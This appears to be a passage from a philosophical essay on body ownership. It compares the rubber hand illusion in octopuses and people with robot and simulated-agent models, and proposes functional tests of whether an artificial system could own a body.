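The strongest protective response so far comes from plain-body octopuses, in Kawashima and Ikeda's *Rubber arm illusion in octopus* (2025). According to Smithsonian magazine's *Octopuses Fall for the Rubber Hand Illusion, Just Like Humans*, the experimenters hid one of the octopus's arms behind an opaque partition and attached a soft gel model arm to the partition where the octopus could see it. They stroked both arms for about eight seconds, then stopped touching the real arm and pinched the fake one with steel tweezers.

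Denise Cadete and Matthew Longo (2025) report in *Body ownership: A Cephalopod has a sense of self* that the octopuses pulled back the real arm in 79 per cent of trials, changed posture in 56 per cent, changed colour in 47 per cent and fled in 25 per cent. They pulled back the arm in no more than 10 per cent of trials in each of three control conditions, where the experimenters stroked the real and fake arms out of step, left the real arm untouched, or paired a curved real arm with a straight fake one.

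The third control is the most useful, because an octopus that had only learned to associate seen touches with felt ones should have reacted even when its arm was curved. The octopuses also pulled the real arm away, which the cuffed mice could not do. This withdrawal is a more specific sign of ownership than arousal is.

The octopus result comes from only six animals, which may not be typical. Scientific American's *Freaky ‘Rubber Hand’ Illusion Works on Octopuses, Too* says that all six octopuses that "met the researchers' test conditions" reacted, which implies that others did not meet them. Kawashima explains in the article that the fake arm had to look real because the human illusion fails with the wrong shape. None of the three controls tested whether this is also true of octopuses, so they show that posture matters but not whether appearance does.

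The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was probably a worm-like creature that lived about 600 million years ago, and Cadete and Longo conclude that the illusion almost certainly evolved separately in the two lineages. Octopus arms can coordinate much of their own movement, and the octopus's central nervous system lacks the orderly maps of the body surface found in mammals. If octopuses defend a fake arm under the same conditions as people despite having such different nervous systems, this favours describing protection by what it responds to and what it does. If octopuses have de Vignemont's protective body map, it can't be a physical layout of the body in the brain.

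Kawashima and Ikeda go further and say that an octopus "experiences body ownership of its arms". Cadete and Longo are more careful. They point out that responses to threat are probably much older than consciousness, so an animal could defend a limb without any experience of owning it. But they also note that the octopuses' responses depended on sight, touch and posture together and involved several bodily systems, which makes a simple reflex unlikely. This is good evidence that the processing is sophisticated, but weaker evidence that the octopus feels anything, because the experiments on people have not established that such processing is always conscious.

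### From a camera and joint sensors to a shifted arm

Researchers can inspect a robot's processing because people wrote it. Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues (2018), in *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection*, describe what they believed was the first rubber hand illusion in an artificial agent to be compared with human data. Their robot finds its arm by minimising prediction error. It keeps a running estimate of the arm's position, uses it to predict what each sensor should register, and adjusts it to reduce the difference between prediction and reading. Noisier sensors have less influence on the estimate.

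The process goes as follows:

1. *Learning.* The robot moves its arm at random and records the angles of three joints along with the place where its hand appears in the camera image. In one example, 46 such pairs were enough for it to learn to predict where it should see its hand for any combination of angles.
2. *Finding the arm.* The researchers cover the arm, so the camera no longer helps. Even when they start the robot with a wrong estimate, the joint readings correct it within about five seconds.
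3. *Touch.* An experimenter touches the covered arm and a fake arm. Infrared sensors in the robot's artificial skin register the first touch, and the camera follows the hand that delivers the second.
4. *Weighing the match.* The robot gives the seen touch more influence the closer it is to where the robot expects its hand to be, and the closer in time it is to the felt touch.
5. *Updating.* The joint readings pull the estimate towards the real arm while the seen touch pulls it towards the fake one. It settles where the two pulls balance.

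To see how this produces drift, we can reduce the arm to a point on a line. Let *x* be the estimated position of the hand, *j* the position according to the joints and *f* the position of the seen touch. Then

rate of change of *x* = (*j* − *x*)/*A* + *w*(*f* − *x*)/*B*

where *A* and *B* are the variances of the two signals and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight from step 4. This leaves out a term that ties the estimate to the robot's prior belief, because the prior itself moves to follow the estimate. It also treats the match between the touches as a simple weight, whereas the real model uses a more complicated function.

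Hinz and colleagues set the variances at 1 for the joints and 2 for the matched touches, and updated the estimate 20 times a second. Suppose the real hand is at 0 cm, the fake hand is at 15 cm and the touches match perfectly, so that *w* is 1. The first update moves the estimate by 0.05 × 15/2, or about 0.4 cm. The second moves it slightly less, because the joint signal now pulls the estimate back towards 0. After a second the estimate has reached about 4 cm, and it eventually settles at 5 cm. If the touches are 0.3 seconds apart, the timing part of their formula, exp(−25 × delay²) with the delay in seconds, reduces *w* to about 0.1, and the estimate settles at about 0.75 cm.

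### People and a robot at different distances

Hinz and colleagues compared the robot with 20 people. They placed the rubber hand 15 to 40 cm from the real one, stroked both in time, and asked participants to mark the position of their index finger with a computer mouse. The average drift was 13 to 15 mm at distances of 15, 20 and 25 cm. At 30, 35 and 40 cm, it was 4 to 8 mm and not reliably different from zero. The robot's estimate also shifted at short distances but not at long ones.

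This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hinz and colleagues had tuned the function that weighs the seen touch to fit the human data. The robot's much larger drift at 10 cm is more informative. They had no human data at that distance because their apparatus could not bring the hands closer than 15 cm, so this result is a real prediction.

The paper's title attributes drift to the merging of errors rather than to a choice between hypotheses. The argument is that a brain choosing between one hand and two would place its hand at one position or the other, whereas people and the robot place it in between. But the causal inference model of Samad and colleagues averages the two estimates, so it can also place the hand in between. Averaging over many people could also hide all-or-nothing shifts.

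Drift and ownership also differed in the human data. Participants' illusion scores, which compared their answers to the illusion and control statements, were above zero at every distance, even where there was no reliable drift, and the two measures did not correlate. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average answer was −5 for the statement that the rubber hand was one's own and 14 for the statement that the two hands seemed to lie closer together. So the robot reproduced a drift found in people who, on average, did not say that the rubber hand felt like theirs. Hinz and colleagues accept that their model might explain the drift but not be enough to explain ownership. The human participants had no asynchronous condition either, and Rohde and colleagues had found that merely looking at a rubber hand makes the felt position of one's own hand drift towards it.

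### An agent that pushes towards the fake arm

A system can reduce prediction error by changing its estimate or by changing the world. If its estimate places the arm further left than the joints indicate, moving the arm left will make the two agree. Models that do both are called active inference models. Rood, van Gerven and Lanillos (2020) built one in a virtual environment in *A deep active inference model of the rubber-hand illusion*. Their simulated agent had a shoulder joint, an elbow joint and a 256 by 256 pixel greyscale camera image, and a neural network learned to predict the image from the joint angles.

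The agent saw a virtual arm to the left of its real arm, to the right or in the same place. A ball touched the virtual hand every two seconds. The matching touch on the real hand followed within a tenth of a second in the synchronous condition and within a second in the asynchronous one. Over 30-second trials, the agent's estimate of its hand's position drifted towards the virtual hand, and its arm pushed in the same direction. The push was weaker when the touches were asynchronous and close to zero when the two arms coincided. People in a similar experiment also pushed involuntarily towards a virtual hand.

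One type of neural network gave sensible pushes to both sides, but the other gave meaningless ones when the virtual arm was on the right. Still, the shifted estimate now affects what the agent does, which it did not in the earlier robot. The push also gives researchers a second measurement to compare with results from people.

Rood and colleagues also brought back the choice between hypotheses. Their agent uses the same rule as the causal inference models to compute the probability that the touches have one source, and uses that probability to decide how much weight to give the image. So error minimisation, which describes how an estimate moves, is compatible with causal inference, which describes how much influence a signal should have on that estimate.

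### A robot that points with a rotated hand

Zhao and colleagues instead used a network of simulated neurons arranged in groups named after brain areas. Their robot, a humanoid called iCub, first watched its own hand while moving at random. The researchers then put a tablet between its eye and its hand. A camera on the back of the tablet filmed the hand, and the screen showed the hand rotated by up to 45 degrees, as in the experiment with monkeys. The robot had to point at a target.

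When the image was rotated by 12 degrees, iCub's aim was off by 12 degrees, so it was relying entirely on vision. At 30 degrees its aim was off by 24 degrees, and at 45 degrees it made no error because vision no longer influenced its aim. Its errors rose and then fell, much like the monkeys' errors, though the monkeys' levelled off earlier.

The other tests took place only in simulation. A hand that looked slightly different from the robot's own produced smaller errors, and a completely different one produced none. A delay of 100 milliseconds weakened the effect, and 500 milliseconds eliminated it. Less accurate proprioception extended the effect to larger rotations. Zhao and colleagues say that this agrees with human studies, but Litwin and colleagues found no relationship between proprioceptive accuracy and the strength of the illusion. When the researchers disconnected the group of neurons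 that first combines sight and proprioception, the effect disappeared.

Zhao and colleagues write that the robot "thinks" a moving hand is its own when a neuron in the output layer fires. Nothing in the model supports that description. The firing means that the network has selected a direction for the arm.

### How much of ownership the robots have

All three systems have binding and relocation. This is unsurprising, because their designers built them to estimate a body's position from several signals. Two also have limited control, because the shifted estimate guides pointing in iCub and pushing in the simulated agent. In the robot of Hinz and colleagues, the estimate does not affect anything else the robot does.

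Only the simulated version of Zhao and colleagues' model distinguishes objects by appearance, and only in a limited way. Its neurons that respond to the sight of a hand respond less to an unfamiliar one, so the network has less visual input to combine with proprioception. On the real iCub, the "fake" hand was always a picture of the robot's own hand. Hinz and colleagues built a robot that gives weight to a touch in the right place at the right time, but they did not test whether it would treat a touched block differently from a touched arm.

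None of the three models protects anything. The researchers didn't threaten the fake arm, and a threat would have had no effect, because harm doesn't matter to the models and they have no response for it to trigger. The models also can't use the result for other purposes, such as deciding which objects to avoid hitting or reporting which arm is the robot's. The animal findings are nearly the opposite. The octopus experiment clearly shows protection but did not measure where the octopus takes its arm to be.

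A matching drift pattern shows that a fairly simple mechanism can produce the drift, so drift in people is not evidence of anything more than a system for estimating where the arm is. The match doesn't show that people use the same mechanism. Error minimisation, causal inference and iCub's network all produce errors that fade when the seen and felt arms are too far apart, so we can't use the fading to determine which of them is right.

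To learn about ownership from such a model, researchers would need to compare people's reports with a quantity other than the model's position estimate. Rood and colleagues' agent has a suitable one, the probability that the touches have one source. Abdulkarim and Ehrsson found with their motorized platform that people's reported ownership can stay about the same while the felt position of the hand moves. Because the agent's probability depends only on the timing of touches, it would also stay the same if someone moved the arm, but it would be just as high for a wooden block.

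## What would count as body ownership in an artificial system

None of the robots in the illusion experiments defends an arm or reports which arm is its own. We have to know what a machine's body is before we can decide what else it would need for body ownership. Identifying the body is easy enough for a robot arm bolted to a table, harder for a program that controls a character in a simulated world, and harder still for one that only exchanges text with people.

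### A body as a boundary

*Embodiment without Body* (Shuqin Ma, 2025) gives the most permissive answer. It defines a body as a physical or virtual boundary that mediates a system's interaction with its environment in a consistent, adaptable and meaningful way. A robot's limbs would qualify, as would a game character or a digital representation through which a program acts online.

Ma's main reason is that people can experience ownership of rubber hands and virtual bodies. If the right pattern of signals can make a person feel ownership of something that isn't flesh, perhaps it could also produce that feeling in a system with no flesh at all. But everyone who has experienced the rubber hand illusion already had a living body, with nerves that carried the touch, so the illusion falls far short of showing that an artificial system could feel ownership.

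Ma separates functional from phenomenal ownership and mainly proposes a way to build the functional kind. On Ma's list, a system with functional ownership can:

- tell its body from the environment
- use its body to achieve goals
- adapt to damage
- work out which signals come from its body
- perhaps protect itself

This covers boundary, control and protection, and part of binding, but leaves out relocation and self-attribution. Adapting to damage is a useful addition because engineers can test it by damaging part of the system.

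The design joins a world model, which predicts what will happen in the environment, with a self-model, which represents the system's own body, states and abilities. When the system acts, it predicts what its sensors should register and compares the prediction with what they actually register. A match confirms that the system caused the change. If there is a mismatch, the system revises its models. Ma thinks ownership depends on this continual matching.

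Matching predictions to results fits agency better than ownership. Kalckert and Ehrsson's participants felt in control of a wooden hand that pointed the wrong way, because it moved when they did, but they didn't feel that it was theirs. Ma's system could use the same matching to confirm that it was moving a cursor or a crane. To exclude these from its body, the self-model would already have to distinguish body from tools, and Ma doesn't explain how it would do that.

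### An agent with one sense

Ma considers an objection that shows how much body ownership depends on the self-model. An agent might have only one sense, such as hearing, and live in a world that contains only what that sense can detect, in this case sounds. Its hearing would fit its world perfectly, so in one way nothing could be more embodied. Yet it is hard to believe that the agent would automatically have a sense of owning a body.

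Ma agrees, and concludes that ownership depends on more than how much sensory information a system receives. The agent would also need a model of itself, an ability to predict how its actions will change what it hears, and a way to tell the sounds it makes from other sounds. With these, it might have a rudimentary form of functional ownership.

This reply is sensible, but it weakens the rest of the proposal. Ma argues from two premises: a body is a functional boundary, and machines can reproduce the multisensory integration behind human ownership. But the agent has a boundary without automatically having ownership, so a boundary is not enough. If the agent could acquire ownership through hearing alone, combining several senses isn't necessary. Only the self-model is left to explain why one agent has ownership and another doesn't. Ma adds that ownership may also require "some form of self-awareness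 or consciousness". If functional ownership required this, nobody could specify it without first explaining consciousness.

Ma's broad definition also gives little help in finding a system's body. The parts that an animal moves directly and senses through are also parts of the organism that has to survive. In a software agent, these can be separate. It might act through an email account, receive images from a camera in another country, and stop working if a data centre floods. The definition gives no clear reason to choose the account, the camera or the data centre as its body.

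A functional specification of body ownership need not mention flesh, but it has to do more than identify a boundary. It has to explain why the system owns what is on one side, by citing something the system does only with that side, such as guarding it or feeling touch there.

### Learning by building

Ma's proposal is only a design. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, argue that building such systems is a good way to discover what a theory has left out, an approach they call "understanding through building". A robot won't work until somebody fills in the steps that the written theory left vague.

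One of their examples, a robot that recognises itself in a mirror, bears directly on Ma's design. On the comparator model, people recognise an action as their own when its predicted and sensed results match. Pablo Lanillos and colleagues, who developed the robot, concluded that this model was too simple and proposed a second mechanism, which learns whether events in the mirror depend on what the robot does. If matching predictions to results isn't enough even for recognising oneself in a mirror, it probably isn't enough for ownership.

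Building robots can also suggest which abilities depend on which. Philosophers have proposed that children must understand that hidden objects still exist before they can conceive of themselves. According to Prescott and colleagues, work with robots suggests that a sense of agency may have to come before that understanding. But a robot can only show that one order of learning works, and infants may follow another.

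Prescott and colleagues are mainly concerned with thought and action, not with how having a self feels. But they think robotics has made substantial progress towards the organisation that Blanke and Metzinger require for minimal selfhood. That organisation includes identification with the body as a whole, a location in space and time, and a "weak" first-person perspective. A robot has the weak perspective if it represents space from a point inside a representation of its whole body. Blanke and Metzinger think subjective experience requires this perspective and something more.

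The robots that researchers currently use to study ownership lack most of what matters on the protective and living-body views. Few robots have artificial skin over their whole bodies, and the skin that exists mostly detects contact without registering it as pleasant or painful. There is also little research on interoception in robots, partly because they don't breathe or digest.

### Regulation and life

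In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is the continuous modelling of one's own internal state. They think internal embodiment is the main thing missing from current AI. They find a good deal of work on external embodiment, but say that nobody has applied internal embodiment, in its biological sense, to multimodal models, which process images and sometimes sound or video as well as text.

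In co-written work, Antonio Damasio argues that signals from inside the body are a different kind of data, because an organism can cope with much wider variation in what it sees than in its internal state. He was among the first to suggest that feelings such as hunger and pain might be the foundation of consciousness, according to Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026).

Their evidence that lacking a body impairs models is weaker. They showed several models a few dots marking the joints of a human figure, which people recognise immediately. Gemini 2.0 took it for a constellation. Some later versions recognised the figure, but all the models tested in October 2025 had trouble when it was rotated by 20 degrees. Neuroscience News' *AI Body Gap*, which reports the paper's publication in *Neuron* in 2026, attributes the failures to a lack of bodily experience. But those later versions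 improved without acquiring bodies, so the earlier ones may only have needed better training.

The tests that Kadambi and colleagues propose are more relevant to ownership. In these tests, an agent would have to keep internal variables such as energy and temperature stable by resting or looking for food, even when this interfered with its task. Simpler agents that regulate themselves already exist, although they are not language models.

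Passing such a test would show that an agent regulates an internal state, but an agent can keep a number called "energy" above zero without connecting it to a limb. *AI Body Gap* also mentions uncertainty, processing load and confidence as states that a system could track, but these are states of a computation, not a body. For regulation to contribute to ownership, the system would have to connect the regulated state to a part that it also sees and moves, as it could with the temperature of the motor in its left elbow.

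Some critics think that no amount of added regulation would be enough. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, holds that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Prescott and colleagues describe a related objection from Sharkey and Ziemke, who point out that animals maintain their own organisation and current robots don't. Adding a program that regulates battery charge probably wouldn't satisfy them, because the robot still wouldn't be keeping itself in existence. Both objections are mainly about subjective experience, so even if they are correct, a lifeless machine could still have all six functional features.

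### Whether awareness of ownership separates people from AI

In *Who Am “I”?*, an article for The Conversation, Renzo Lanfranco (2025) draws on his group's experiments with two rubber hands to argue that body ownership is partly what makes people different from AI. He concludes that the close link between ownership and awareness highlights "a key gap between humans and current artificial systems".

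The experiments don't support this conclusion, because Lanfranco and colleagues tested only people. To show a gap, we would also need a reason to think an artificial system could not produce the same link between choices and clarity ratings.

Suppose a very simple program receives a noisy measurement of the delay for each hand, picks the hand with the shorter delay, and prints "clear" if the two measurements are far apart and "unclear" if they are close. Its choices and ratings would improve together because both depend on the same measurements. Its ratio of meta-d′ to d′ would be about 1, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 in people, but nobody would conclude that the program was aware of owning a hand.

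Lanfranco also suggests that if information about the body almost always reaches awareness, maintaining a stable, embodied self may be one of the core functions of consciousness. Even if it is, this would not show that consciousness requires such a self. Perhaps people are always conscious of the tastes they detect, but a being with no sense of taste could still be conscious.

We can still make the more modest claim that if current AI systems have no sense of body ownership, they lack something central to human consciousness. Most of them probably do lack this sense, but that is because of how they are built, and we could have said so before the experiment. Lanfranco limits his own claim to AI "in its current forms". His group explains the link between body ownership and consciousness functionally, in terms of broadcasting, so their explanation doesn't rule out the same link in a future system.

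### What the embodiment indicator measures

Researchers who assess AI systems for consciousness often use lists of indicators, which are properties that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published an influential list in 2023. Its embodiment indicator, as reproduced in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), requires a system to model "output-input contingencies, including some systematic effects", and to use the model in perception or control. These contingencies are the ways a system's outputs change its later inputs. For example, when a robot turns its camera left, everything in the image moves right.

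In their 2025 update, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Butlin and colleagues use indicators to help judge how confident we should be that a system is conscious. An indicator is therefore only evidence, and a system that has one may still not be conscious.

The embodiment indicator requires much less than ownership does. A program that controls a building's heating could predict how each adjustment will change its thermometer readings and use the predictions to save fuel. It would seem to satisfy the indicator without having to treat the building as its body. *Agent AI Towards a Holistic Intelligence* (2024) says that its AI agent fulfils the principle of embodiment because the agent learns from the relationship between its actions and their outcomes. That is a generous reading, since a system can learn which actions succeed without modelling how they change its input.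 Even on a strict reading, the indicator mostly concerns control.

People who sit still during the rubber hand illusion can also feel ownership without any current output, so ownership is clearly different from the indicator. This doesn't prove that ownership could develop without learning how movement changes what one sees and feels, because these people have been learning that all their lives.

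A newer list, in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), is stricter. It requires continuous two-way links between a system's senses and its actions. The system must also have learned how its actions change its input, and detect when the input doesn't change as expected. Another indicator is that the system perceives its surroundings in terms of what its particular body can do. This comes closer to ownership, but drivers can see whether their car will fit through a gap without experiencing the car as part of their body. None of these indicators covers whether the system protects one object as its own.

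### Three systems

The six functional features are more demanding. The table applies them to a text-only language model, a current robot run by a multimodal model, and a robot that monitors and defends its own hardware. The robot in the middle column is based on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, as Kadambi and colleagues described it in October 2025. The robot on the right is hypothetical, although researchers have built several of its abilities into separate robots, including a star-shaped one that continuously models its own body.

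| Feature | Text-only language model | Robot run by a multimodal model | Robot that monitors and defends its hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Absent | Plausible but untested | Depends on whether it links damage signals to what it sees |
| Boundary | Absent | Untested | May be only a list of parts |
| Relocation | Absent | Untested | Untested |
| Control | Absent | Present | Present |
| Protection | Absent | Untested | Present, but may be only a fixed reflex |
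| Self-attribution | In words only | In words, with an unknown basis | Depends on what its reports are based on |

"Absent" in the first column means absent for the model's own body. The model may still contain detailed information about human bodies and be able to generate an explanation of why people accept a rubber hand as their own but reject a block.

#### A text-only language model

A language model can write "my hand hurts" in a story and "I don't have a body" in answer to a question. Neither sentence is good evidence about the model, because its training explains both. It learned from text written mostly by people, who have bodies, and developers can train it further to describe itself in a particular way. The denial is true of a text-only model, at least if a body is something it can sense and move, but the model didn't have to check anything to produce it.

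Models also make mistakes about simpler facts. Kadambi and colleagues report that DeepSeek and other models commonly answered "ChatGPT" when asked to identify themselves, which was the most probable answer in the context. They add that a model can keep up a persona, such as a Victorian poet, without estimating any internal state of its own.

People may still find such statements convincing. Macrine (2026) argues in *The Embodied Hijack* that throughout human evolution, only living, vulnerable beings with bodies could hold a fluent conversation. Fluency was therefore good evidence of such a being, and people may still respond to it as such even when they know they are talking to a program. This is a hypothesis about people, but it gives us a reason to distrust our impression that a model means what it says about its body.

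Looking inside the model may not solve the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes a study that used models' internal activity as a kind of lie detector. Models that said they were conscious appeared to be sincere, and models that denied it appeared to be lying. But this result could still come from copying human text. The same doubt would apply to a model that sincerely claimed to have hands.

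Reports from people in the rubber hand illusion are better evidence, despite the dispute about suggestion, because they change with the timing of the touches and the posture of the hand. Researchers could test a language model similarly by inserting two series of numbers into its text. One would be live readings of the power used by the chips running the model, and the other would be a recording from the same chips on another day. The model would write answers of different lengths, then identify which series was live.

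If a model could report better than chance, with no other clues, whether its activity was affecting a signal, its report would depend on a fact about its own hardware. This would be more interesting than any statement about having a body, but it would still be closer to agency than to ownership, because the model would have detected only its effect on the signal.

#### A robot run by a multimodal model

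Gemini Robotics plans movements, estimates the position and state of objects, and operates robotic arms, so it clearly has control. It can also run on different machines, including the ALOHA 2 robotic arms and the humanoid robot Apollo. Kadambi and colleagues report that its spatial reasoning component doubled the completion rate on unfamiliar tasks compared with the basic Gemini 2.0 model. But such tests measure how well the robot deals with the world, and a robot could do well on them without treating its arm differently from any other useful object.

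A better test would repeat the experiment in which monkeys and the iCub robot reached for a target while seeing a shifted image of their arm. If the robot combines sight and joint signals as people seem to, its errors should shrink when the shift is large or when a block replaces the arm. This would test binding, boundary and relocation together.

To test self-attribution, researchers could show a robot two identical arms, only one of which moves or is touched in time with the robot's own arm, and ask which one belongs to it. The instructions must not reveal the answer, especially if the robot is controlled by a model that can run several machines, because its designers may tell it which one it is connected to. A robot that repeats this information has an accurate description of its body but hasn't identified the body for itself. Changing the timing of the touches should change both the robot's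 answer and how it reaches.

A test of protection has to compare the robot's arm with something equally fragile, because a robot that avoids every collision may only be careful. If the robot gave up part of its task to save its own arm, but not to save an identical arm beside it, that would be some evidence of protection. Researchers would have to make sure that losing either arm affected the task equally, since otherwise the robot might protect its own arm only to finish the task.

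#### A robot that guards its own hardware

Whether a robot has a sense of body ownership depends on whether it protects an object *because* it has identified that object as part of its body. Protective behavior alone is not enough, since an electric kettle also switches itself off before it burns out. A robot could likewise monitor the heat and wear in its joints, stop to cool down, and pull its arm away from a falling weight without identifying the arm as part of its body.

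The best evidence would be the robot mistaking a fake arm for its own. Researchers could repeat Kawashima and Ikeda's octopus experiment with the robot, touching a fake arm in time with the robot's hidden arm and then bringing a clamp towards the fake one. If the robot pulled back its hidden arm, and did so much less when the touches were out of step or the fake arm had the wrong posture or shape, its defences would depend on what it took its body to be. A robot with only a temperature switch would not react, since its sensors would detect no damage. A robot that pulled back from every approaching clamp would also fail the test.

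Researchers could also disconnect one of the robot's arms and leave it on the table. A robot that protects a list of registered parts might go on defending the arm, while one that keeps track of its body should eventually stop, and should start defending a replacement once it is attached. The robot's reports about which arm is its own should change at about the same time, because otherwise self-attribution would be separate from the information that guides its defensive behavior.

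If a robot passed all these tests, it would be reasonable to say it had functional ownership. Sharkey and Ziemke's objection would remain, since engineers would still repair the robot and supply its power. People also depend on others for food and medical care, but their cells constantly rebuild themselves, unlike the robot's parts. The objection could therefore be correct about a real difference without showing that the robot lacked any of the six features.

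Whether the arm would also *feel* like the robot's own is a separate question, as the argument from absent feelings suggests. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* argues that even if an AI built on current principles had every proposed marker of consciousness, we should remain undecided about whether it was conscious. If so, we should be equally undecided about whether this robot would feel that the arm was its own, however well it guarded it.
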